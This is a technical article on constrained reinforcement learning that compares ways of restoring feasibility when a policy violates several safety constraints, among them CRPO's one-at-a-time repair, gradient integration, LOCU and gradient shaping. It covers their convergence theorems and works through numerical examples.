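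The origin, the nearest feasible point, is only 3.9 away from the start. A path to it consisting only of repairs would be 7.35 long, and the rest of the total length of nine is overshoot from steps of fixed length. A tolerance of 0.5 saves one update but accepts a point that still violates constraint 1 by 0.29. Kim and colleagues describe a variant that stops repairing as soon as the trust region contains a policy that satisfies every constraint, then returns to the ordinary constrained update. After six repairs the origin is 0.90 away, so this variant could finish in seven updates.

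The repair order doesn't change the number of updates here, but it does change how unsafe the intermediate policies are. The fixed order drives the violation of constraint 2 up to 6.5, nearly twice its initial value, before repairing it. Adding up both violations after every update gives 27.1 for the fixed order and 17.6 for largest first. An agent that has to run each of these policies to collect data would actually incur the extra violations.

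### Why the repairs come to an end

Repairing one constraint at a time works because a short enough step towards one constraint's boundary reduces the distance to every feasible point. Suppose the boundary of the chosen constraint is a distance $D$ away and the update moves a distance $\ell$ straight towards it. Every feasible point lies on or beyond that boundary, so the squared distance to any feasible point falls by at least $2\ell D - \ell^2$, which is positive when $D$ is more than half the step length. In the running example, the squared distance to the origin starts at 15.25, and each repair of a boundary at least 1 away reduces it by at least 1, so at most 15 such repairs are possible. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) uses the same idea for convex constraints, with an algorithm that always steps against the largest constraint.

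A repair can therefore increase another violation and still bring the policy closer to the feasible set. This argument fails when the boundary is very near, because a fixed step overshoots it and may end up further from the target. The ninth update does this, ending up further from the best feasible point, $(0, 1.98)$. CRPO's tolerance deals with this problem by leaving violations alone if they are too small for a step of that size to repair reliably.

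For real policies, Xu and colleagues replace the squared distance with the KL divergence from the best feasible policy $\pi^*$ to the current policy. Their first theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and a policy with a separate parameter for each state-action pair. Each step follows the natural policy gradient, the direction $H^{-1}g$ (or $-H^{-1}b_i$ for a repair), with a fixed step size $\alpha$. A repair then multiplies each action's probability by $\exp(-\alpha \bar Q_i/(1-\gamma))$, where $\bar Q_i$ is the estimated cost that follows the action, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This shifts probability from actions with higher estimated costs to actions with lower ones.

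The central inequality of the proof is

$$\alpha \sum_{t \in \mathcal N_0} \left(J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\right) + \alpha\,\eta\, N_{\text{repair}} \;\le\; D_0 + E,$$

where $\mathcal N_0$ is the set of updates whose policies passed the test, $N_{\text{repair}}$ is the number of repairs, $D_0$ is the initial divergence and $E$ collects the errors from finite steps and imperfect estimates. A repair happens only when a cost exceeds $d_i + \eta$, while $\pi^*$ keeps the same cost at or below $d_i$. Each repair therefore brings the policy closer to $\pi^*$ by about $\alpha\eta$, whichever constraint the algorithm has picked. Since the divergence starts at a finite value and cannot become negative, the repairs must eventually leave room for reward steps.

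### What the theorem guarantees

Xu and colleagues set $\alpha$ and $\eta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, with $\eta$ large enough to keep the right-hand side of the inequality below $\alpha\eta T/2$. It follows that a run that begins with nothing but repairs must find an acceptable policy by update $T/2$. At the end of the run, with high probability,

$$J(\pi^*) - \mathbb E\left[J(\pi_{\text{out}})\right] \le \frac{K}{\sqrt T}, \qquad \mathbb E\left[J_{C_i}(\pi_{\text{out}})\right] - d_i \le \frac{K}{\sqrt T} \quad\text{for all } i,$$

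where $\pi_{\text{out}}$ is the randomly chosen output, the expectation is over that choice, and $K$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}/(1-\gamma)^{1.5}$ for $|\mathcal S|$ states and $|\mathcal A|$ actions. Some feasible policy has to exist, but the initial policy can be anything.

Halving both bounds takes four times as many updates. Each update also needs more accurate estimates, which take roughly $T$ rounds of learning, so the total work grows about sixteenfold.

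The constants are large. The proof prescribes

$$\eta = \frac{2\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}\sqrt T}\left(3 + D_0 + 3c_{\max} + c_{\max}^2\right),$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the highest cost of a single time step. Take a problem with 25 states, four actions, $\gamma = 0.9$, costs of at most 1 per step and an initial policy that acts at random. The tolerance can then be as large as $5{,}300/\sqrt T$. No policy can have an expected cost above 10 in this problem, so until $T$ reaches about 280,000 the test may accept every policy. A tolerance of 0.1 could require 2.8 billion updates. The theorem describes how the error shrinks with training, and nobody should read a recovery time for a robot from it.

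A second theorem covers policies represented by a neural network with one hidden layer of width $m$. It adds an error proportional to $m^{-1/8}$, so halving this error requires a network 256 times as wide. The prescribed tolerance also contains a term that grows with $m/\sqrt T$, so wider networks must be trained for longer.

Kim and colleagues derive a separate bound for sequential repair with random selection, again for a policy with one parameter per state-action pair. They assume that some policy satisfies every constraint by a margin $\zeta$, which replaces CRPO's tolerance. A policy exactly at a constraint's threshold is still worse than this policy by $\zeta$ on that constraint, so small repairs make progress and the algorithm reaches all the original thresholds in finite time. The step size must be below $\zeta(1-\gamma)^2/(2c_{\max})$, which is 0.00005 for $\zeta = 1$, $\gamma =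 0.99$ and $c_{\max} = 1$.

### The last policy is a different matter

CRPO's guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from the saved list, but people usually deploy the policy they have at the end of training. In the running example, CRPO takes two reward steps after the nine repairs, and the second violates constraint 1 by 0.81. A repair brings the point back, the next reward step violates the constraint by 0.78, and this continues as long as the steps have length 1. The feasible points on this path soon have a loss of about 4.6, not far from the best possible 4.1, but a run that stops after one of these reward steps ends with a violation of about 0.8.

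Every saved policy has passed the test, so whichever one is drawn at random exceeds each threshold by at most $\eta$ plus the estimation error. Only the reward guarantee relies on averaging. Primal-dual methods, which alternate between updating the policy and the multipliers, lack this protection for individual policies. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the classical guarantees for these methods apply to a random draw from all the policies of the training run, and that an individual policy may violate the constraints badly.

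With a single constraint, the cost of CRPO's last policy can also be bounded. The lemmas behind the first theorem imply that one update changes the expected cost by less than $\eta$, and that a repair never raises the cost it targets if the estimates are exact. Once one policy has passed the test, the cost therefore stays below $d + 2\eta$. This bound doesn't extend to several constraints, because repeated repairs of one can keep raising the cost of another, as the first three updates of the fixed order do. It also doesn't cover the last policy's reward.

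Theorists have since proved results for the last policy, but mainly for methods with multipliers, as in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) and *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026). According to Lu and colleagues, the earlier results all rely on extra regularisation terms for the policy and the multipliers. CRPO has no multipliers, so those proofs don't apply to it. Whether similar results hold for switching methods with several constraints seems to be an open question.

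Lu and colleagues' algorithm uses multipliers together with a quadratic penalty on the violation. After $T$ rounds, its last policy has a reward gap and a violation of order $1/\sqrt T$, the same rate as for CRPO's randomly drawn policy. But in theory, this guarantee for the last policy still takes a lot of computation, because each round contains its own optimisation problem. The total comes to about $1/\varepsilon^6$ gradient evaluations for an accuracy of $\varepsilon$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ policy updates for CRPO.

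Smoother reward and cost functions may not make one-at-a-time repair converge faster. Upadhyay, Moon and Hashemi (2025), in *Optimization via First-Order Switching Methods*, studied this for the switching gradient method, an older algorithm by Naum Shor that applies CRPO's rule to convex problems. Ordinary gradient descent needs about $1/\varepsilon$ steps when the function is smooth, but their bound for the switching method remains at $1/\varepsilon^2$. They attribute this to the abrupt change of direction at the constraint boundary, which resembles descent on an objective with a heavy penalty that has a kink there. They argue that the slower rate is inherent, but they support this with the analogy and an analysis of the method's dynamics, not a full proof. One of their remedies is to switch gradually between reward and cost.

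### Is CRPO's rate still better than that of multiplier methods?

Xu and colleagues compared their result with a primal-dual method that Ding and colleagues analysed in 2020. With function approximation, the reward gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$ for both methods. The bound on the violation also shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$ for CRPO, but only as $1/T^{1/4}$ for the primal-dual method. Reducing that bound tenfold therefore takes 100 times as many updates with CRPO and 10,000 times as many with the primal-dual method. These are upper limits on the violation, so the difference doesn't prove that primal-dual methods are slower in practice. The 2020 analysis also assumed that some policy satisfies all constraints strictly.

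Two newer papers make the comparison look dated. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) analyses a method with regularised multipliers and notes that a slightly stricter threshold turns its bound on the violation into a guarantee of no violation, without any change to the algorithm. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) also uses safety margins, which shrink over time. Its algorithm, Flex-DOME, reaches exactly zero violation and a reward within order $\varepsilon$ of the optimum after about $\varepsilon^{-4}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ iterations. Neither result improves the $1/T^{1/4}$ bound for the original algorithm and setting, but both show that a stricter threshold can often remove a small remaining violation.

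The same trick can be used with CRPO. If the threshold is set to $d_i - \eta$, a policy that passes the test meets the original limit up to estimation error, provided that some policy can satisfy the stricter limits. The policy will probably earn somewhat less reward as a result.

### Which constraint to repair, and when it matters

The CRPO theorem holds whichever violated constraint the algorithm repairs at each step, and the number of constraints doesn't appear in its bound. The choice can be arbitrary because the proof uses the same worst-case minimum for the progress from every repair, although better choices can make more progress than that.

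A fixed order is easy to implement and lets a designer put the most important limit first, but violations of the constraints at the end of the list may get much worse before the algorithm reaches them. Random selection gives each violated constraint a chance of being repaired at every update. Repairing the largest violation amounts to replacing all the constraints with a single constraint on the largest violation. Upadhyay and colleagues extend their method to several constraints this way.

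However, which violation is largest depends on the units. Measuring a cost and its threshold in units half as large doubles the violation without changing the policy. In the running example, if constraints were chosen by distance to the boundary instead, repairs would alternate strictly between the two constraints, starting with constraint 1, and would also take nine updates. When estimates are noisy, choosing the largest violation also favours whichever cost the current batch of data overstates.

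The angle between the cost gradients usually matters more than the selection rule. For two linear constraints with boundaries at distances $D_1$ and $D_2$, the total length of the repairs needed to reach both boundaries is

$$\frac{D_1 + D_2}{1 + \rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, measured with $H$. (This assumes that both constraints need repairs of their own.) In the running example $\rho$ is $-0.45$, which gives the 7.35 from above. If the gradients were perpendicular, the length would be 4.07. At $\rho = -0.9$ it would be 41, even though each boundary on its own would be just as close as before.

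When the gradients agree, repairing one constraint also lowers the other cost. With the distances of the running example and $\rho$ above about 0.63, three repairs of constraint 1 would be enough to satisfy both. Sequential repair has little disadvantage in such cases, and none when there is only one constraint. Each update also needs only one gradient, which saves computation, although checking the constraints still requires an estimate of every cost.

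### CRPO's own experiments

Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two small simulated control tasks, each with two constraints. In Cartpole, the agent moves a cart along a track to keep a pole upright and earns a reward of 1 for every time step, up to 200. One cost counts the steps the cart spends in five forbidden bands, which cover about a fifth of the track. The other counts the steps in which the pole leans by more than 6 degrees. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-link arm for 500 steps and earns reward when the tip is at a given height. One cost penalises applying torque while the first link swings in a prohibited direction, and the other does the same for the second link.

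The researchers compared CRPO with PDO, a primal-dual method, and with TRPO without constraints. CRPO and PDO also used TRPO for their policy updates, on networks with two hidden layers of 128 units, and the results are averages over 10 training runs. CRPO had a tolerance of 0.5 in both tasks. PDO's multipliers started at zero, and the researchers chose a learning rate for them of 0.005 in Cartpole and 0.0005 in Acrobot.

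TRPO earned the most reward but violated the constraints. CRPO's costs fell below their limits much sooner than PDO's and then stayed almost exactly at those limits. PDO ended with policies that satisfied the constraints, but during training it tended to enforce them too strictly or too loosely, and it earned less reward than CRPO. The paper presents these results only as curves, so it doesn't give the number of updates either method saved.

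The results support the claim that CRPO is easy to tune, though less strongly than the paper suggests. On Acrobot, tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10 produced nearly identical curves. But a cost can reach 500 in an Acrobot episode, so even the largest tolerance is only 2% of the possible range. PDO's slow start may also be partly due to its multipliers, which had to grow from zero before they had any effect.

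The main gap on recovery is that the experiments include neither CPO nor PCPO and don't compare different ways of choosing which constraint to repair. The paper also doesn't report whether the two costs in each task conflict, which is when repairing one constraint at a time is slow. Kim and colleagues later tested a fixed repair order on a robot with three constraints, and it reached feasibility more slowly than a method that used all three gradients at once.

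## How does a joint quadratic program repair several constraints together?

When cost gradients conflict, much of the movement in one-at-a-time repair undoes earlier steps. Kim and colleagues avoid this with gradient integration, which computes each update from the gradients of all the constraints together. It does this by solving a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. In the running example, gradient integration reaches the feasible set in four updates instead of nine.

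### The program and the step

Gradient integration is a recovery rule, so it runs only when no policy in the trust region satisfies all the constraints. It then solves

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \tfrac12 \Delta^T H \Delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad b_i^T\Delta + m_i \le 0 \;\text{ for all } i, \qquad m_i = \min\left(\sqrt{2\delta\, b_i^T H^{-1} b_i},\; c_i + \zeta\right).$$

The program finds the shortest step, as measured by $H$, that lowers each predicted cost $i$ by at least $m_i$. For a violated constraint, $m_i$ is the violation $c_i$ plus a slack $\zeta$, capped at the largest decrease that one step inside the trust region could achieve for that constraint alone.

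A step that meets several of these requirements is usually longer than the trust region allows. The algorithm therefore keeps the direction of the solution $\Delta^*$ and shortens the step to the edge of the region:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \min\left(1,\; \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{\Delta^{*T} H \Delta^*}}\right)\Delta^*.$$

If there is only one constraint and its boundary is out of reach, the solution is exactly CPO's recovery step. With several constraints, the solution is $-H^{-1}\sum_i \lambda_i b_i$, where the weights $\lambda_i$ are non-negative. The solver finds only one weight per constraint, however many parameters the network has, and recomputes the weights at every update.

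Capping the required decreases keeps the constraint with the most distant boundary from dominating the update. If two gradients are perpendicular, the boundaries are 10 and 1.5 away, and the maximum step is 1, the uncapped program moves 0.99 towards the far boundary and 0.15 towards the near one. With the cap, it moves 0.71 towards each. Kim and colleagues give a different reason for the cap, which is to keep constraints with large gradients from dominating. That reason doesn't quite fit the program, because a boundary is often distant when the gradient is small. Changing the units of a cost also multiplies $b_i$ and $c_i$ by the same factor, which leaves the inequality unchanged when $\zeta = 0$, with or without the cap.

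The slack $\zeta$ limits how high the cost can go for constraints that the policy already satisfies. Their $c_i$ is negative, so the inequality lets the cost rise, but only to $\zeta$ below the threshold. If the threshold is 10 and $\zeta$ is 2, a cost of 5 may rise to 8, but a cost of 9 must fall to 8. With $\zeta = 0$, the cost may rise to the threshold.

### Four updates in the running example

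The running example starts at $(-2.5, -3)$ with violations of 2.5 and 3.5 and a maximum step of 1. With $\zeta = 0$, both required decreases are capped, at 1 for constraint 1 and at $\sqrt5 \approx 2.236$ for constraint 2. The inequalities become

$$\Delta_1 \ge 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_1 - 2\Delta_2 \le -2.236.$$

The shortest step that satisfies both constraints is $(1, 1.618)$. Its length is 1.902, so the algorithm shortens it to $(0.526, 0.851)$. This lowers the first violation by 0.526 and the second by 1.176. Each reduction is 53% of what a full step against that constraint alone would achieve.

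| Update | Solution of the program | Actual step | New point | Violation of 1 | Violation of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | $(-2.50, -3.00)$ | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| 1 | $(1.00, 1.62)$ | $(0.53, 0.85)$ | $(-1.97, -2.15)$ | 1.97 | 2.32 |
| 2 | $(1.00, 1.62)$ | $(0.53, 0.85)$ | $(-1.45, -1.30)$ | 1.45 | 1.15 |
| 3 | $(1.00, 1.07)$ | $(0.68, 0.73)$ | $(-0.77, -0.57)$ | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| 4 | $(0.77, 0.57)$ | $(0.77, 0.57)$ | $(0, 0)$ | none | none |

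Both violations fall at every update. By the third update, constraint 2 is close enough to being satisfied that its cap no longer applies, and the step turns towards constraint 1. The fourth solution is 0.95 long, so it needs no shortening and ends exactly at the origin. Four updates are the fewest possible with steps no longer than 1.

In the full algorithm, the fourth update would be ordinary, because the trust region around $(-0.77, -0.57)$ already contains feasible points. That update also optimizes reward and would end at about $(0, 0.07)$.

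The joint program's intermediate policies are also safer. Their violations of the two constraints, added up after every update, total 8.0, compared with 17.6 for sequential repair that always picks the larger violation and 27.1 for sequential repair in a fixed order.

The difference grows as the gradients conflict more. If the cosine between them were $-0.9$ and both boundaries were as far away as before, the nearest feasible point would be 9.1 away, and gradient integration would reach it in ten updates. Sequential repair would cover a distance of 41.

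PCPO's extension to several constraints also uses all of them in every update, but it projects onto one after another, so the outcome depends on the order. After the reward step to $(-2.82, -2.05)$, projecting onto constraint 1 and then constraint 2 ends at $(-0.82, -0.41)$, which violates constraint 1 by 0.82. The reverse order ends at $(0, -1.54)$, which violates constraint 2 by 3.08. Repeated rounds of projection would eventually satisfy both constraints. The quadratic program computes both corrections together, so it has no order to choose, and it accounts for how each correction affects the other cost before the policy moves.

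### Why the updates reach the feasible set

Kim and colleagues prove that gradient integration satisfies all constraints after finitely many updates under these assumptions:

- Each cost is a differentiable, convex function of the parameters.
- The gradient of each cost changes at a rate of at most $L$.
- The eigenvalues of $H$ never fall below some positive number.
- Some policy keeps every cost more than $\zeta$ below its threshold.
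- The trust-region size $\delta$ is no larger than a constant $E$.

The proof has two stages for each cost. In the first, the cost is so high that the cap on its required decrease applies. The predicted decrease is proportional to the step length, while the error from curvature is at most proportional to the square of the step length. For short enough steps, the predicted decrease is larger than the error, so the cost falls at every update.

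In the second stage the cap no longer applies, so $c_i + \zeta$ is no larger than the decrease one step could achieve. In the proof, $\delta$ is also small enough that a single step at this stage can achieve a decrease of at most $\zeta$. Therefore $c_i \le 0$, and the policy already satisfies the constraint when the second stage begins. Later updates can't violate the constraint again, because their target is $\zeta$ below the threshold and this margin is larger than the curvature error.

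The theorem therefore needs a positive slack, and a small slack allows only small steps. Kim and colleagues write that $E$ is proportional to $\zeta$, but the formula in their proof contains $\zeta^2$. Halving the slack therefore halves the permitted step length and reduces the permitted $\delta$ to a quarter. In the running example, a step of length 1 can lower the cost of constraint 2 by 2.24, so the theorem would require a slack of at least 2.24 for that step. With a slack of 0.1, it would allow steps of at most 0.045. The four updates above succeeded with a slack of zero, so these conditions are sufficient for recovery but not necessary.

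### Do the assumptions hold for neural networks?

Most of the assumptions Kim and colleagues make are false or impossible to check for neural-network policies. They call these assumptions reasonable because other work on multi-task learning and trust regions also relies on them.

Expected cost can fail to be convex even when the policy has only one parameter. Suppose an agent makes a single decision and takes a risky action, at a cost of 1, with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The expected cost is then $p$, which isn't convex in $\theta$ because it curves upwards while $p$ is below one half and downwards after that. It is nearly flat where the agent is almost certain to take the risky action, which is also where recovery is most needed.

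The same policy violates the eigenvalue assumption. Here $H$ is the single number $p(1-p)$, which approaches zero as the policy becomes more certain of either action. With $\delta = 0.001$, one update can lower the cost by about 0.022 at $p = 0.5$ but by only 0.0014 at $p = 0.999$. Even without the guarantee, repeated recovery steps would still bring $p$ from 0.999 down to 0.1 in roughly 50 updates.

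Nonconvexity can cause worse problems in larger networks, where a violated cost may have a local minimum above its threshold. The cost's gradient is zero there, so gradient-based recovery rules have no direction to follow, even if feasible policies exist elsewhere.

Small eigenvalues are easier to deal with. Implementations commonly add a constant to the diagonal of $H$, called damping, which keeps the eigenvalues above zero but makes the measure of KL divergence less exact. In *LOCU*, Lim and Yoo (2026) reduced the damping in their trust-region algorithm and changed two other numerical settings at the same time. Reward rose slightly, but results varied more between runs. They attribute this variation to eigenvalues near zero.

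The assumption of a strictly feasible policy conflicts with Kim and colleagues' advice to make $\zeta$ as large as possible and set it to the smallest threshold. In their experiments with walking robots, the thresholds were 2.5 for losing balance, 2.5 for low body height and 40 for badly timed footsteps, and $\zeta$ was 2.5. With these values, the theorem requires a policy with a balance cost below zero. Costs can't be negative, so no such policy exists and the theorem never applies at the recommended setting.

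This setting makes recovery cautious. The program aims for a balance cost of zero, and if a robot already satisfies the balance limit, the program doesn't let that cost rise while other constraints recover. Recovery can end before the cost reaches zero, because the ordinary update takes over as soon as the trust region contains a policy that meets the original thresholds.

Nobody can compute $E$ for a network, because it depends on unknown curvature constants. Kim and colleagues used $\delta = 0.001$ and, based on experiments, advise staying below 0.003. The theorem also assumes exact costs and gradients, but real training estimates both. It explains well why the method works in well-behaved problems, but it can't guarantee that a particular robot will recover.

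### No proven advantage over sequential repair

A proof that gradient integration recovers doesn't show that it recovers faster than sequential repair. Kim and colleagues looked for such a result in the simplified setting of their bound for sequential repair, with a margin of $\zeta$ and steps of fixed size $\beta$. There, gradient integration needs a number of updates of at most

$$T_{\max} = \frac{2\,|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\,c_{\max} D}{\beta(1-\gamma)^2\zeta - 2\beta^2 c_{\max}},$$

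where $D$ is the KL divergence from the best feasible policy to the initial one. The formula for sequential repair is the same. For the small problem used earlier to illustrate CRPO's constants, the best choice of $\beta$ with $\zeta = 1$ gives a limit of about 22 million updates for both methods.

Before its last simplification, the bound does contain a term that differs between the methods:

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\left\|\sum_i \lambda_i A_{C_i}\right\|},$$

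where $A_{C_i}$ is the vector of cost advantages for constraint $i$. The larger this ratio is on average, the fewer updates the bound allows. Sequential repair puts all the weight on one constraint. If two advantage vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, sequential repair gives a ratio of 1 and equal weights give $2/\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. If they point the same way, both give 1.

Kim and colleagues argue that spreading the weights would shorten the worst case if advantages followed a normal distribution. They acknowledge that real advantages don't, and they don't claim a proven benefit. The two methods also pass through different policies, so a better ratio at any one policy doesn't determine which run ends sooner. The geometry of the running example is convincing for linear constraints, but for neural networks the comparison depends on experiments.

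### When no update lowers every violated cost

Gradient integration needs a direction that lowers all the violated costs. A classical result on linear inequalities, Gordan's theorem, describes when one exists. Either some direction $\Delta$ has $b_i^T\Delta < 0$ for every violated constraint, or there are non-negative weights $\lambda_i$, not all zero, with

$$\sum_i \lambda_i b_i = 0.$$

Exactly one of the two is true. For two constraints with nonzero gradients, the second case means the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. With three constraints, the second case can be harder to spot because any two of the costs may still have a common descent direction. For example, three gradients of equal length at angles of 120 degrees add up to zero, so no direction lowers all three costs, although some direction lowers any two of them.

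In a network with thousands of parameters and a handful of constraints, the constraint gradients are more likely to nearly cancel than to cancel exactly, which is rare. When two boundaries are both out of reach, gradient integration achieves a fraction $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ of the best possible decrease for each constraint, where $\rho$ is again the cosine between the gradients. This is 71% for perpendicular gradients, 22% at $\rho = -0.9$ and 7% at $\rho = -0.99$. When the gradients nearly cancel, the predicted decreases are so small that noise in the estimates can easily reverse them.

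If the costs are convex and the weighted gradients of the violated constraints add up to zero, the current policy minimises the weighted sum of their violations. That sum is positive, and a feasible policy would make it zero or negative, so no feasible policy exists. Without convexity, feasible policies may still exist elsewhere, because the gradients can also cancel at a policy that doesn't minimise the sum globally.

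### LOCU: a common descent direction with protected constraints

Lim and Yoo developed LOCU (Löwdin-Orthogonalized Constraint Updates) for problems with many overlapping or conflicting constraints. They were concerned that gradient integration's quadratic program becomes ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors in the gradients cause large errors in the weights.

Lim and Yoo found that, on a simulated two-legged robot with six constraints, gradient integration gave large weights to constraints that hardly responded and very small weights to those that most needed correction. The robot exceeded its limits on body tilt and height about thirtyfold. These constraints had strong gradients, while others, such as energy use, had weak ones. Lim and Yoo attribute the problem to the quadratic program rather than the solver, because a modern solver reported inaccuracy in only 2 of about 24,900 updates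 of a related program.

The cap probably contributes, because it makes every distant constraint require the same step length regardless of its violation. If two perpendicular gradients have lengths of 30 and 0.1, the second receives 300 times the weight of the first, so both get an equal share of the step. Equal shares are reasonable if both directions are accurate, but a weak gradient may be mostly noise, in which case half of the step follows the noise.

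LOCU first drops any constraint that no step in the trust region could break, along with any whose gradient is close to zero. The second rule can also drop a violated constraint on a flat part of its cost. LOCU then groups gradients that are nearly parallel and uses one from each group to build its coordinates, though it still enforces every constraint it has kept. In a version of the robot task with 18 constraints, many of them redundant, about five remained relevant on average by the end of training.

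The next step gives the algorithm its name. Let the columns of a matrix $S$ be the natural gradients (the gradients multiplied by $H^{-1}$) of the reward and the representative costs, and let $O = S^T H S$. Löwdin orthogonalisation, a method from quantum chemistry, replaces these directions by

$$E = S\,O^{-1/2}.$$

The columns of $E$ have length 1 and are perpendicular when measured with $H$. An update is then $\Delta = Ew$ with only a few unknowns $w$, and the trust region becomes the ball $\|w\| \le \sqrt{2\delta}$. Löwdin's method treats all directions alike, whereas the more familiar Gram–Schmidt procedure makes them perpendicular one by one and passes errors from earlier directions on to later ones. In exact arithmetic, the change of coordinates does not change the best update, so its benefit is numerical stability.

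When the policy violates some constraints, LOCU looks for the shortest vector among all weighted averages of their gradients:

$$\min_{\alpha}\left\|\sum_{i \in \mathcal V}\alpha_i \bar b_i\right\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha_i \ge 0,\; \sum_{i\in\mathcal V}\alpha_i = 1,$$

where $\mathcal V$ contains the violated constraints and $\bar b_i$ is the gradient of cost $i$ in the new coordinates. Unless this vector is zero, moving in the opposite direction lowers every violated cost. Finally, LOCU goes as far as the trust region permits in this direction while keeping each satisfied constraint at or below its threshold, according to the linear model.

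In the running example, the gradients are $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, -2)$, and the change of coordinates isn't needed. Their shortest weighted average is $(-0.5, -0.5)$, with three quarters of the weight on the first gradient, so LOCU's step is $(0.71, 0.71)$, which reduces each violation by 0.71. Adding the gradients, which is how Lim and Yoo describe recovery in their CPO baseline, would give the step $(0, 1)$ and leave the first violation unchanged.

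After three such steps, the violations are 0.38 and 1.38. The fourth overshoots the first boundary by 0.33 and leaves a violation of 0.67 on the second. At the fifth update, LOCU only needs to repair constraint 2. An unrestricted step would violate constraint 1 again, so the algorithm stops at that constraint's boundary, at the feasible point $(0, 0.77)$. LOCU takes one more update than gradient integration because it doesn't use the sizes of the violations and doesn't return to the ordinary update until the policy satisfies every constraint.

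Gradient integration divides progress equally between the constraints in terms of distance, while LOCU in this example divides it equally in terms of cost, so its step depends on the units. Doubling the numbers for cost 2 and its threshold would change LOCU's first step to $(0.8, 0.6)$, although the problem is the same. With zero slack, gradient integration would take the same step as before.

Protecting satisfied constraints can also remove the guarantee that a step lowers every violated cost. Suppose two violated costs have gradients $(-2, -1)$ and $(2, -1)$, and a third constraint, with gradient $(1, 1)$, is exactly at its threshold. The common descent direction, $(0, 1)$, would break the third constraint. The best permitted step of length 1 is $(-0.71, 0.71)$, which lowers the second violation by 2.12 but raises the first by 0.71. No direction lowers both without raising the third cost,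 so gradient integration's program with zero slack has no solution. LOCU returns a step that lowers one violated cost and raises the other.

Lim and Yoo describe LOCU as a local control method without a global convergence guarantee, and they don't claim that it always reaches the feasible set.

### Gradient shaping

The same conflicts arise in methods that use Lagrange multipliers. These methods add up the cost gradients, weighted by their multipliers, before updating the policy. As Lim and Yoo point out, the length of this sum depends on the angles:

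$$\left\|\sum_i \lambda_i \tilde b_i\right\|_H^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i^2\|\tilde b_i\|_H^2 + 2\sum_{i<j}\lambda_i\lambda_j\langle \tilde b_i, \tilde b_j\rangle_H,$$

where $\tilde b_i = H^{-1}b_i$ and the subscript means that lengths and angles are measured with $H$. With two gradients of length 1 and multipliers of 1, the sum has length 2 if they point the same way, 1.41 if they are perpendicular and 0.45 at a cosine of $-0.9$. Safety thus has less than a quarter of the influence in the last case that it has in the first, although the multipliers are the same. The opposite problem occurs when a designer adds several similar constraints, because their gradients overlap and push the policy much harder than intended.

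*Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced GradS to reduce both effects. GradS keeps the multipliers but adjusts how the cost gradients combine, based on the angles between them. It therefore adds to existing multiplier methods, whereas gradient integration and LOCU compute a separate recovery step.

The paper tested GradS on simulated robots with PPO-Lagrangian, a common multiplier method, and expressed costs relative to a threshold of 1. Each result is the average of five training runs. On two of the tasks, GradS had an average reward of 23.7 and a cost of 0.98. Without shaping, the reward was 1.7 and the cost was 1.08. CRPO, which repairs one constraint at a time, had a slightly higher reward of 24.8, but its cost was 1.39. A variant called Min-Max had a reward of 4.7 and a cost of 1.30.

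The main benefit in these tests was therefore higher reward, since plain PPO-Lagrangian was already close to the cost limit but earned almost no reward. GradS didn't fully solve the safety problem either. Its average cost was 1.11 on one of the two tasks, and 1.04 with a standard deviation of 0.81 on a third task.

Lim and Yoo object that GradS uses ordinary angles between parameter vectors, which can misjudge how two constraints interact. Take two parameters with

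$$H = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

and cost gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The gradients are perpendicular in the ordinary sense. Measured by their effect on the policy's behaviour, their cosine is $-0.9$, which is a severe conflict. GradS also inherits the difficulty of tuning the multipliers. When Lim and Yoo tried it with many settings of a PID controller for the multipliers, only a narrow range kept the costs reasonably stable.

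### When no policy satisfies all constraints

All of these methods assume the designer's constraints are compatible. Suppose a robot has to move faster than 0.9 metres per second and slower than 0.7, and each rule has a cost of 1 for every time step that breaks it. Every time step breaks at least one rule. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the two expected costs add up to at least 100, so no policy can meet thresholds of 10 and 10. A robot could meet thresholds of 50 and 50 by moving too slowly half of the time and too fast the other half.

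Mistakes like this are easy to avoid when there are only two rules, but harder to notice when the rules interact through a robot's dynamics. An algorithm may also have to learn its constraints from data. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026), a paper on agents that copy demonstrations, notes that learning constraints this way may make them more likely to be incompatible.

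In a one-parameter example, the constraints are $x \ge 1$ and $x \le 0$, and the maximum step is again 1. Any $x$ between 0 and 1 violates both constraints, and the two violations add up to 1. Their gradients are $-1$ and $+1$, so they cancel.

| Method | Start at $x = 0.5$ | Start at $x = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient integration, $\zeta = 0$ | no solution | moves to 2, then 1, then no solution |
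| LOCU | stays at 0.5 | moves to 2, then 1, and stays there |
| Sequential repair, fixed order | alternates between 1.5 and 0.5 | moves to 0, then alternates between 1 and 0 |
| Alternating projections, no reward | alternates between 1 and 0 | alternates between 1 and 0 |
| Penalty on squared violations, equal weights | stays at 0.5 | settles at 0.5 |

At 0.5, gradient integration would need a step of both at least 0.5 and at most $-0.5$. The published algorithm has no rule for this case because its theorem assumes it can't occur, so an implementation needs its own fallback.

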